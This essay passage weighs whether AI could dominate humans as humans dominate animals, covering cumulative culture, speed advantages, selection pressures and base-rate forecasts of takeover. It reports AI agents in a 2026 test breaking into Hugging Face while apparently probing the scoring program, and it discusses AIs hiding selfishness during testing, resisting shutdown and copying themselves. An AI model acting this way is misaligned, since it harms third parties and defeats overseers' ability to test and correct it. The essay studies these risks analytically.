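The children worked for stickers instead of food, with larger and more attractive stickers at the later stages.

Of 33 chimpanzees that had the box in their groups for 30 hours, one reached the third and last stage and four more reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchin monkeys had reached the second stage and none the third. The children, aged three or four, had only two and a half hours, but 15 of the 35 reached the third stage. They told each other which button to push, copied each other and gave away stickers 215 times. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave another any food. Every child who reached the third stage had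 received help or copied others.

That last finding looked like evidence that a child could not find the solution alone, but the researchers had not tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, a team that included two of the original researchers, later did this in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, and some children solved the third stage without help. Some researchers define cumulative culture as producing something that no individual could have invented alone, and the box experiment does not show children doing that. The difference between the species remains, but it could partly reflect the children's individual ability or their interest in the box.

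Chimpanzees also seem reluctant to replace a method that works, which would limit how many improvements a group can accumulate. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to open a box and then let them watch another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with 167 American children aged three to five, most of whom switched to the better method.

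### Animal culture

Animals nevertheless have more culture than scientists once thought. Chimpanzee groups differ in how they crack nuts, extract honey and fish for termites, and the primatologist Christophe Boesch argues that some groups' techniques build on simpler ones. But *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that he infers this history from present differences, because nobody observed the techniques developing.

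Two experiments published in 2024 give more direct evidence. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a peanut machine with 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary for three months, and none of them worked out how to use it. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill. Alice Bridges and colleagues found that bumblebees could learn to solve a two-step puzzle from trained bees, although bees without a trained companion failed to solve it in up to 24 days.

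These animals learned something from others that they had not discovered alone, so the human capacity for culture may differ from theirs only in degree. But over many generations, a small difference in how reliably learners copy could produce a gap in power so large that it looks like a difference of kind. Suppose a technique has 20 steps. If learners pick up each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of them learn the whole technique. If they pick up each step correctly 80 per cent of the time, about 1 per cent do, and the technique will probably die out before anyone improves it.

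### Henrich's case for culture

*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, makes the fullest case that this process explains human success. Henrich argues that people are not especially good at surviving by their own wits. Robert Burke and William Wills, who led an expedition across Australia, starved in 1861 in country where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people also ate, but did not know how to prepare it safely. Their intelligence was no substitute for the knowledge that local people had built up over many generations.

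Groups can also lose such knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Inuit of north-western Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to build kayaks and make bows. The survivors went without both for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. During that time they were much less able to hunt, even though their brains had not changed.

Henrich still gives brains a role, since he thinks culture and biology changed together. Cooking, for example, made food easier to digest, which allowed smaller guts and larger brains, and larger brains let people learn more from one another. He argues against the idea that humans first became brilliant individuals and then used their brilliance to invent everything they needed.

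Henrich's account supports the comparison with conquered peoples, and the Greenland case suggests how a ruler could weaken its subjects. AI systems could not easily make people less intelligent, but they could separate them into small groups and let skills be lost as the people who had them died.

### What AI would have more of

Culture is a weaker objection to the second species argument than Chapman's version suggests, because the capacity for culture is itself cognitive. Herrmann and colleagues measured that capacity with cognitive tests, and toddlers did much better than apes. Social learning may also improve individual problem-solving. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that zoo orangutans from the more sociable Sumatran species solved problems better than those from the more solitary Bornean one, as they would if evolution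 for social learning also made animals better at learning alone. The first premise can therefore still hold in a modified form, which is that humans control other animals because their cognitive abilities let knowledge accumulate.

AI systems would probably be very good at accumulating knowledge. A human expert needs 20 or 30 years of training, and much of that expertise is lost when the expert dies. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that an AI could copy itself within minutes and would not grow old. An AI could also absorb far more text than a person. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), or perhaps 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion words in 70 years, so the model's training text amounted to more than 3,500 such lifetimes of reading.

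AI systems might not need anyone to teach them, either. In Zwirner and Thornton's *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015), people made baskets to carry rice, and those who could only examine earlier baskets improved as much as those who had a teacher. An AI can also learn from books, software and machines without their makers' help.

The argument from culture can also support the opposite conclusion. In 2021 Ngo debated how far AI development would resemble human evolution with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Ngo argued that human brains probably don't work very differently from chimpanzee brains, because the two are so similar and diverged so recently. He thinks that a few small adaptations let humans start accumulating culture, which then favored further adaptations. AI systems learn from human culture from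 the beginning, so they have already had the benefit of this step and can't repeat it.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied that AI systems might develop a "super-culture" that doesn't work with humans, and that small gains in reliability could have very large effects. For example, if one uncorrected mistake ruins a 1,000-step project, a worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, the worker succeeds more than one time in three. Real workers check for mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but the example shows how a party with no wholly new ability could complete projects that another almost never could.

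### Whether a second gap of kind is possible

The physicist David Deutsch denies that AI could ever be to people what people are to chimpanzees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument draws on computing, where any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds became universal in a similar way when they became able to create explanations, so such minds can differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology.

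In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from history. Humans have technology that improves from one generation to the next and a symbolic language that can express physics, and chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls this a "zero-to-one" difference, which cannot happen twice. An AI could predict the motion of the planets slightly better than people do, but that improvement could not be as large as the step from having no physics to having some. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish do not understand humans because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people could understand the general nature of many minds more capable than their own.

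One weakness of Vinding's argument is that nobody can easily list the abilities that all humans lack. The step humans have reached looks like the last one partly because the people judging it have not taken another. Deutsch's argument avoids this problem if universality is the top of the scale, but he has not proved that human minds are universal in the way computers are. Even if a person could follow any explanation given unlimited time and paper, we would still know little about what someone with 40 working years and a limited attention span could understand.

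Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom argues that this last form is possible by pointing to people who have normal intelligence in most respects but lack one specific talent, such as recognising faces. If some people lack talents that extra thinking time does not easily replace, there may be other talents that no human has but an AI might.

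Deutsch could accept the first two forms and would dispute only the third. Nobody knows who is right, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out before such an AI existed. But a gap of kind may not be necessary for AI rule, because differences of degree can be decisive. Vinding supplies a good example, although he uses it to make the opposite point. On the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players, a beginner might score 300. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2,882, and a perfect player might reach about 3,600. Vinding concludes that the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But the scale also predicts results:

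expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D* ÷ 400))

Here *D* is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and the weaker player's score counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Against an opponent rated 718 points higher, Carlsen could expect to score about 1.6 in 100 games. He would lose almost every game, even though he would understand the rules completely, and probably many of his opponent's moves once he had time to study them.

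### How speed alone could be enough

Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster. An AI would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because a single thought might take it a vast number of cycles. Current chatbots commonly write 50 words a second or more, about 20 times as fast as people talk.

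In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one contributor compares living among much faster minds to being awake only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. That person would be as clever as anyone else and could understand each change, given time to study it, but several more months would pass before they caught up with one month's events.

The physical world would slow a fast mind down, since crops still take a season to grow and experiments take time to run. If *w* is the share of a research project that consists of such waiting, and the AI does the rest *s* times as fast as people, then

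overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people makes progress about nine times as fast if waiting takes up 10 per cent of the time people would need for a project. If people need five years to understand and copy each of its inventions, the AI makes 46 years of progress at the human rate in that time. That is roughly the gap between the armies of 1914 and those of 1960, which had jet bombers and hydrogen bombs. If waiting takes up half the time, the AI is only about twice as fast and makes ten years of progress, a lead people might be able to live with.

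Humans could be universal explainers, as Deutsch believes, and still never catch up with AI systems that changed faster than people could learn. The Mapuche could copy Spanish cavalry because Spanish methods of war changed slowly enough for them to learn. Deutsch would answer that people can speed up their own thinking with the same computers that AI systems run on. That is a good reply while people control the computers, but under AI rule they would need the AI systems' permission to use them.

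### What test scores leave out

AI systems already exceed the best humans at some demanding tasks. No one has beaten a leading chess program in an ordinary tournament game since 2005. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI systems have continued to improve at mathematics since.

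People still seem to be ahead on other measures. A child has usually heard no more than about 100 million words by the early teens, and Llama 3 trained on roughly 100,000 times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the model knew far more than a child does. But by Chollet's definition of intelligence, which concerns how efficiently a system learns, the child may well be more intelligent.

Brock argues that a good intelligence test needs an account of what intelligence is and a reason to think the test measures it. A test of power would need more, because power also depends on what other people do. Albert Einstein would have outscored most politicians of his time on a physics test, but he commanded no army. An AI that solves every problem on a mathematics test has perhaps shown that it could help design a weapon, but not that anyone would build the weapon or hand it over to the AI.

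Tests also tend to leave out opponents. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a cleverer one who can still turn. People might use the same method against AI systems, for example by setting up an automatic shutdown that nobody could cancel. However, an AI could also make such commitments, and might more easily make them convincing.

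Present AI systems can't maintain themselves, which is the clearest difference between having a high score and having power. Economics from the Top Down's *No AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) argues that if people stopped repairing the servers that run ChatGPT and cut their power, its intelligence would last a few seconds at best. People also mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations that these systems depend on, whereas gorillas find their own food.

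This dependence gives people power over AI systems today, but only if they are willing and able to stop work together, as was true in British India.

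## How AI differs from a rival species

People design AI systems, supply most of what they learn from, can talk to them and can cut their power. Gorillas had no part in making humans and no way to switch them off. Each of these differences gives critics a reason to doubt the comparison with animals.

### Machines that people breed

People choose which AI systems to train, copy, sell and delete, whereas no ape chose which early humans would have children. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks these choices matter more than how intelligent the systems are. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he answers the gorilla problem by pointing out that gorillas and humans are both products of natural selection, a brutally competitive process that tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Intelligence alone doesn't supply goals, so a superintelligent machine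 with a different history might not have the goal of dominating anyone.

Boudry thinks dogs are a better guide. For thousands of years, people have killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and most breeds are now friendly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated by that definition, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. A domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed one to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

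Boudry and Friederich were responding to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three. If a company has one AI that is easy to switch off and another that runs half its operations, it will probably keep the second when it cuts costs. AI systems that are hard to remove therefore become more common, even though nobody wanted that. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" may likewise outperform one that never breaks it. Hendrycks expects such competition to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power, and he thinks many generations of AI could pass within minutes.

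Boudry and Friederich point out that the three conditions also hold for poodles, which did not become ruthless. The outcome depends on who does the selecting and what they want. This is a good reply as long as the selectors can see the trait they are selecting against. Breeders can see when a dog bites, but an AI that understood the test could behave well until it was over. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an AI that was already selfish would hide its selfishness, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point against Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out other origins. An AI might protect itself because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. As Russell puts it, in a line quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry replies that this argument rests on contested assumptions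 about how thinking and motivation are connected.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests easily miss rare disasters.

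Testing can miss a rare failure that happens often once an AI is widely used. If an AI fails catastrophically once in ten million uses, 10,000 tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. If people then use the AI a billion times a day, it fails about 100 times a day.

Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also spent millennia judging only behaviour and appearance, without understanding genetics. But a badly bred dog could hurt only the people near it, and breeders could learn from the injury. He also argues that AI "goals" are narrow, temporary targets, unlike the permanent drives of an evolved animal, and that an AI nobody is using will stay idle forever.

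In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The incident supports Boudry's argument, since the agents showed no sign of an evolved hunger for power. But it also makes that argument less reassuring, because it shows that a narrow goal can be enough to turn hundreds of agents against people who never agreed to take part.

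OpenAI contained the agents and still decided which models to train next, so the agents had not gone feral by Boudry's definition. But Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to measure how close a system is to evolving by itself, because the line between the two scenarios is otherwise hard to enforce.

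People select which AI systems get copied, as breeders select animals, and this is a good reason to doubt that AI rule will begin. It gives much less reason to expect AI rule to end, because AI systems that ruled humanity would presumably do the selecting themselves. Boudry and Friederich think such systems might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. The systems could then keep or remove whatever gentleness people had bred into them.

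Boudry also takes comfort from evolution's record, writing that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, viruses often become milder and arms races rarely end in permanent victory. But parasites and viruses spare their hosts because they need them. Even the milder strains of Australia's rabbit virus killed most of the rabbits they infected.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People sometimes suggest that a powerful AI would trade with humans instead of killing them, and others reply that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this reply misunderstands ants, which could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue to a crack inside a wall. People can't force ants to do this work, and killing the ants would yield at most their crumbs.

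Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of something like sugar. She allows $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging, whereas human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

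People can't hire ants because they can't explain the job or promise a reward, and ants may not be able to keep a promise. Even a deal as simple as "leave the house and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides if they could make it. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle to trade would not exist. Trade also seems to need very little language. At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, wild macaques steal visitors' glasses and phones and return them for food.

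Grace concedes that humans might eventually have less to offer AI systems than ants could offer humans. Economists' partial answer is that a party can be worse at everything and still be worth trading with. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 circuits or clean 100 solar panels, and a person can design one circuit or clean 10 panels. In the time the AI takes to clean 10 panels, it could design 10 circuits, while the person could design only one in the time they take to clean 10. Both are therefore better off if the person cleans 10 panels in exchange for more than one circuit but fewer than 10.

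This assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If it can cheaply build another robot, it won't pay a person more than the robot would cost for the same work:

highest hourly wage = (person's output ÷ robot's output) × hourly cost of the robot

If a robot works 10 times as fast as a person and costs $2 an hour, an employer would pay a person at most 20 cents an hour for the same work. A ten-hour day would earn $2, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Tractors displaced working horses in much the same way, by doing the work for less than the price of feed. Hendrycks argues more broadly that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer in return, and he expects AI systems to treat people similarly once they no longer need human help.

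Grace notes that a person can still offer to get out of the way or to leave the machines alone, neither of which requires skill. But people also need land, water and energy, and an AI might want these for itself. A history of trade does not protect the weaker side either. In the eighteenth century the Creek and Cherokee sold British traders huge numbers of deerskins. By the 1830s the trade had dwindled and American settlers wanted the land, so the United States forced most of both peoples to move west.

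### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to make trade more reliable by giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Their reason is human safety rather than the welfare of AI. An AI that can't own anything has nothing to lose, and it can't trust a promise of payment that no court will enforce.

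They describe the present relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose humans and AI each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then prefers to attack, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose next that trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each side. An AI that expects humans to hold back now does better by holding back too, because it gets 5 instead of 4. It would still attack if it expected an attack, so each side also needs some reason to trust the other.

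The arrangement depends on people remaining useful. If human work loses most of its value, so that peace is worth only 3.5 to the AI, the AI again prefers to attack. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might work best while AI systems are strong enough to be dangerous but still need people, a period that could be short or long.

Contract rights that humans grant today might not last under AI rule, because AI systems would then decide whose contracts counted. Robin Hanson has suggested that AI systems might respect human property anyway, to avoid weakening laws they would also rely on in dealing with one another. History offers little support for this. A legal system can work well for the people it recognizes while giving others no protection. French courts in Saint-Domingue, for example, enforced contracts between colonists while treating enslaved people as property.

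### Mothers, babies and pets

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, looks for safety in AI's affection for people instead of in exchange with them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts". Hinton expects that most superintelligent AIs with this instinct would not want to remove it, because they would not want people to die.

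Babies get their way surprisingly often, but it is too strong to say that they control adults. A crying baby can wake an exhausted adult several times a night, and the adult usually wants to respond. However, the baby can't choose where the family lives or who looks after it, and if its mother leaves, it can only cry.

Pets are another model besides the mother and baby. Cats and dogs also get food and attention from a more intelligent species, and Americans spend roughly $150 billion a year on their pets. Yet owners decide whether a pet may breed and when a vet should end its life, and American shelters killed around 600,000 cats and dogs in 2024. Affection can also harm the animal. Many people like a pug's flat, babyish face, and breeders have exaggerated it until many pugs struggle to breathe. An AI that loved people could similarly encourage whatever it found most appealing about them,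 which might not be what they valued in themselves.

The greatest difference between babies and people under a maternal AI is that babies grow up. Good parents prepare a child to manage without them, and the child eventually matches their abilities and may look after them in old age. People would stay children unless the AI helped them become its equals. Hinton has also compared AI to a "cute tiger cub" that may want to kill its owner when grown. In that comparison the AI grows up, which seems closer to what is happening.

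Hinton's hope is also in tension with Boudry's. If AI lacks selfishness because natural selection did not shape it, it presumably lacks maternal care for the same reason. Developers would have to create that care deliberately and preserve it in every later version. They might succeed, since they have already made chatbots patient and polite, but maternal care often requires sacrifice, which politeness does not require of an AI.

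### What AI learns from people

AI systems learn from human records, including moral philosophy, love letters and the arguments of people who opposed slavery. Early humans had no comparable record of what gorillas thought. An AI ruler might therefore understand its subjects' hopes far better than people understand an ape's.

The same records describe slaughterhouses and laboratory animals, usually without protest, so an AI can also learn how an intelligent species treats a weaker one. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, three IBM researchers propose a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats less capable agents (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025). They imagine a household robot that lives with a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot earns rewards only for keeping the house clean, safe and efficient. It could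 help the pet reach its charger, or shut the pet out to save electricity. The researchers would then ask the robot to justify what it did.

The proposal has no results yet, and its scoring is puzzling. To pass, an AI must score highly for using weaker agents, controlling them and preserving itself, but its care for them need only fall within a limited range. The formula does not score moral justification, although the researchers call it crucial. Nor does the formula guarantee their claim that an AI that passed would avoid "domesticating" humans, since an efficient factory farmer might also pass.

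In 2025 Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues tested language models on 1,003 statements that favoured some species over others. The models usually recognised the bias but rarely condemned it. They also tended to write justifications for harming farm animals but refused to do so for other animals, a distinction many people also make. On questionnaires, the models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than human participants did, but they more often chose to save one human over several animals.

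That last preference may not reflect loyalty to humans. When the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for either. When the animal was the more capable, they tended to favour it. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models value mental capacity rather than membership of a species. If a superintelligence kept that attitude, it would have a reason to rank itself above people. However, the models' answers may not predict how they would act, just as people's answers about animals are a poor guide to the food they buy.

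Roman rule over Greece suggests that a ruler's admiration for its subjects may not protect them for long. Educated Romans learned Greek, hired Greek tutors and loved Greek literature. Through this education, the emperor Nero came to admire Greece so much that he declared it free and exempt from tax in AD 67. Vespasian reversed this a few years later, and the Greeks had no means of stopping him.

### The five routes under AI rule

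People under AI rule could at least try all five routes that conquered peoples used: copying their rulers' tools, making themselves indispensable, exploiting divisions, appealing to morality or law, and outlasting their rulers.

To copy their rulers' tools, people would need AI systems of their own. Anyone can already download fairly capable models, and a stolen copy of a ruling AI would include everything it had learned. But unlike the horses that the Mapuche took from Spain, a stolen AI might share its rulers' goals and refuse to cooperate. People would also need computers to run it on. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. AI rulers who controlled those factories could keep people from building anything comparable. People could therefore copy their rulers' tools only if they kept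 independent computers and the knowledge to use them.

People's labor would give them the most power at the beginning, when AI systems still relied on human engineers, miners and electricians. A general strike could then force concessions, though strikers would need food that didn't depend on the machines they had stopped repairing. Once robots could build and repair other robots, people would lose this power, probably gradually and without an announcement. They would have to strike before AI rule became unbearable, because by then their work might no longer matter.

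Divisions among AI systems could last longer. Companies and governments are building rival systems with different instructions, and Hendrycks expects many kinds of AI rather than one. Boudry thinks people will need tame AI systems to hunt down feral ones, much as Cortés needed Tlaxcala against the Aztecs. But Tlaxcala ended up under Spanish rule, and an AI ally that defeated the others might be just as hard to get rid of. The alliance would improve people's position only if they could still control the ally after it won.

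The rival systems might also prefer one another's company. Hendrycks argues that natural selection among AI systems would favour those that help their own kind, and notes that people are far more closely related to cows than to any AI. In biology, a gene that makes an animal help its relatives tends to spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so selection favors helping a sibling only when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Two exact copies of an AI would have a relatedness of 1, so copies that helped each other would spread whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. The calculation would give no weight to people. But it applies only if selection shapes AI systems, and identical copies could still come into conflict if they had different orders. The widespread cooperation in the attack on Hugging Face suggests that people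 should not rely on such conflict.

People making moral and legal appeals to AI rulers would have an advantage over other species, because AI systems understand human languages and know the arguments that ended slavery. People could also speak for themselves, while apes need lawyers to speak for them. But Gandhi's campaigns put pressure on a government that answered to voters, some of whom were ashamed of what it was doing. AI rulers might not answer to voters or be able to feel shame. If they did respond, they might improve people's lives without giving up any power, as judges have done for individual apes. An appeal would restore people's standing only if they won something they could then defend, such as control of their own land and power stations.

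### Rulers that need not die

The fifth route, waiting for the rulers to decline, would be the hardest to judge. Human rulers age and die, and their subjects have often benefited. After Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, his generals spent decades fighting over his empire. Subjects can also hope for a gentler heir or a new generation with different morals. Animals have benefited from generational change too, since many of the people who turned against whaling grew up after whale oil had lost its importance.

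An AI need not age, and it could keep backup copies of itself in many places. It would not need an heir, and it could check each copy for changes in its goals. No animal or conquered people has faced a ruler like this. Humans as a species dominate gorillas, but each person dies within about a century. Long-lived institutions such as the Catholic Church are perhaps the nearest human example, but new members with new ideas replace the old ones.

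A long life could also make a ruler more willing to fight. Suppose a war against humans would use up 50 units of an AI's resources, and the land it seized would then bring in one unit a year more than trade with people would. The AI would need 50 years to recover the resources it had used. An elderly king might not think such a war worthwhile, but an AI that expected to last for thousands of years might.

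AI systems have weaknesses that could shorten their rule. Their chips wear out and need electricity, so they would depend on mines, factories and power stations for as long as they ruled. A war between AI systems or a fault shared by every copy could destroy them quickly. People would then recover if enough of them had survived and could still grow food without machines. They might have lost that ability if AI had cared for them for generations, as farmers care for dairy cows.

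An AI that can last for ever won't necessarily do so. Developers now replace their leading models every few months. If Hendrycks is right about competition, AI rulers could go on replacing one another at that pace or faster. But the fall of one AI ruler would not necessarily free anyone, just as gorillas have remained under human control when human empires have fallen.

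## What probabilities the record supports

AI has never ruled humans, so a forecaster who wants a probability has to estimate it from the history of animals or conquered peoples. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff relied mainly on animals. His reference classes leave out extinct humans, and he gives the most weight to a class he calls the emergence of a "relatively superintelligent" species.

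Freitas-Groff treats the arrival of superhuman AI as one more case of a much more intelligent species appearing among others. He estimates what share of other species such newcomers drove extinct, and uses that share as a starting point for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He also estimates what share of other species' resources the newcomers captured, and uses it as a starting point for the share of the future that AI would control.

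| First fifty years | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Resources captured | almost 0% | 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |

Both the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and the geometric mean, which he calculates from odds, give more weight to the estimates he trusts more. Like the Living Planet Index, the geometric mean is sensitive to a few very small values. The decimals suggest more precision than the method has, since the same document later gives 8.24 and 0.907 per cent for extinction.

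### Dividing by the number of apes

The high estimates come from the share of large mammals that died out after people reached their continents, which Freitas-Groff puts at 50 per cent of species, or 67 per cent of genera. He divides the species figure by eight, the number of living great ape species including humans, to get 6.25 per cent, and by 450, roughly the number of primate species, to get 0.11 per cent.

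His reason is that other apes and primates are also fairly intelligent, and as far as he knows none of them has driven another species extinct. Humans might be unusual among intelligent species, in which case the group's average record would be a better guide to a new one than the human record.

These divisions greatly lower the average. Weighting the undivided 50 per cent equally with the two divided figures, 6.25 and 0.11 per cent, gives an arithmetic mean of 19 per cent and a geometric mean of 3 per cent. Freitas-Groff divides the resource estimates in the same way, though some were already small. For example, people and their domesticated animals make up only about 0.016 per cent of the weight of all living things, and Freitas-Groff divides that by 450 too.

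Dividing by eight gives AI a 1 in 8 chance of affecting humanity as humans affected large mammals, and a 7 in 8 chance of being as harmless as an orangutan. Dividing by 450 reduces the first chance to 0.2 per cent. Someone who doubts that intelligence explains human power might accept odds of 1 in 8, but the number of ape species doesn't support those odds, because it would still be eight if AI were certain to be dangerous. The 450 is harder to defend because it includes lemurs and marmosets, while the forecast concerns machines more capable than people. Freitas-Groff expects some primates to be much less intelligent than the class requires, but thinks that whales and other intelligent animals outside it offset them in the count.

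However, a forecaster who refuses to divide has a class with only one member, *Homo sapiens*. Freitas-Groff tries to enlarge it with invasive mammals, which also bring new abilities to a place suddenly. Each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals did not raise it. But invasive mammals are a poor model of a superintelligence, and including them mainly lowers the average.

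None of this measures whether a species could recover from human dominance. Extinct species can't, and the resource figures record what humans took but not whether anything could take it back. Freitas-Groff's overall estimates have means of about 0.03 to 4 per cent for extinction and about 16 to 26 per cent for AI control of resources. He says only that the risk including permanent disempowerment should lie somewhere between the two. He also points out that AI control of resources could in theory increase what humanity achieves, so even his estimates for that outcome are not estimates of AI rule.

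### A new species or a new invention

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, have often given low probabilities of an AI catastrophe. In an online exchange, one AI researcher argued that their views on the subject deserve almost no weight. He said they had repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, and that the main argument he had heard from them was that new technologies rarely cause extinction. He thinks that is the wrong base rate, because superintelligence would be more like a new, smarter species than an ordinary technology.

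A critic called this circular because the researcher was using his own opinions about AI to dismiss people who disagreed with him. The critic would start from the superforecasters' estimates and move towards the estimates of those who had predicted AI progress better, but wanted to know how far to move. The researcher answered that most of the disagreement is about which base rate to use, and that bad arguments are a legitimate reason not to defer to someone.

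The researcher is right that the choice of reference class needs an argument, and a forecasting record can't provide one. But his evidence about benchmarks supports only part of his case. A forecaster who underestimated test scores may well underestimate how soon powerful AI will arrive, but that error is weaker evidence of how they would misjudge what powerful AI would do.

Freitas-Groff's figures also suggest that the choice between species and inventions matters less than either side assumed, at least for extinction. Over fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 3.94 per cent for his class of threatening inventions and 6.69 per cent for new species. The geometric means reverse the order, with 2.78 per cent for inventions and 0.524 per cent for species. The researcher's preferred base rate is alarming only if he also does not divide by the number of apes. The figure for inventions is shaky because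 no invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the estimate depends heavily on what Freitas-Groff assumed before he looked at any cases.

No invention has ever ruled anyone, so the history of inventions provides no evidence of how long such rule would last.

### Forty trials or one

The record of human dominance over animals contains no case of a species regaining its standing. Suppose that people have domesticated 40 species. The observed rate of recovery would be 0 out of 40, but few people would conclude that recovery is impossible.

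Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to handle such cases in the early nineteenth century. As the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect*, Laplace imagined an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, with every proportion equally likely. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If the first *n* draws are all white, then

chance that the next ball is black = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

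If each of the 40 domesticated species counts as a separate trial, and none has recovered, the chance that the next dominated group will recover is 1 in 42, or 2.4 per cent. But all 40 species have had the same ruler. If they count together as one trial, the chance is 1 in 3.

The same facts therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 14, depending only on whether the cases are treated as independent. Each draw from the urn is informative because it doesn't depend on the others. But once we know that sheep failed to escape human control, learning that goats also failed adds little, since the same herders kept both behind the same fences. Counting 500 breeds of cattle as separate trials would give a probability of 1 in 502, even though the extra trials would add no information about AI.

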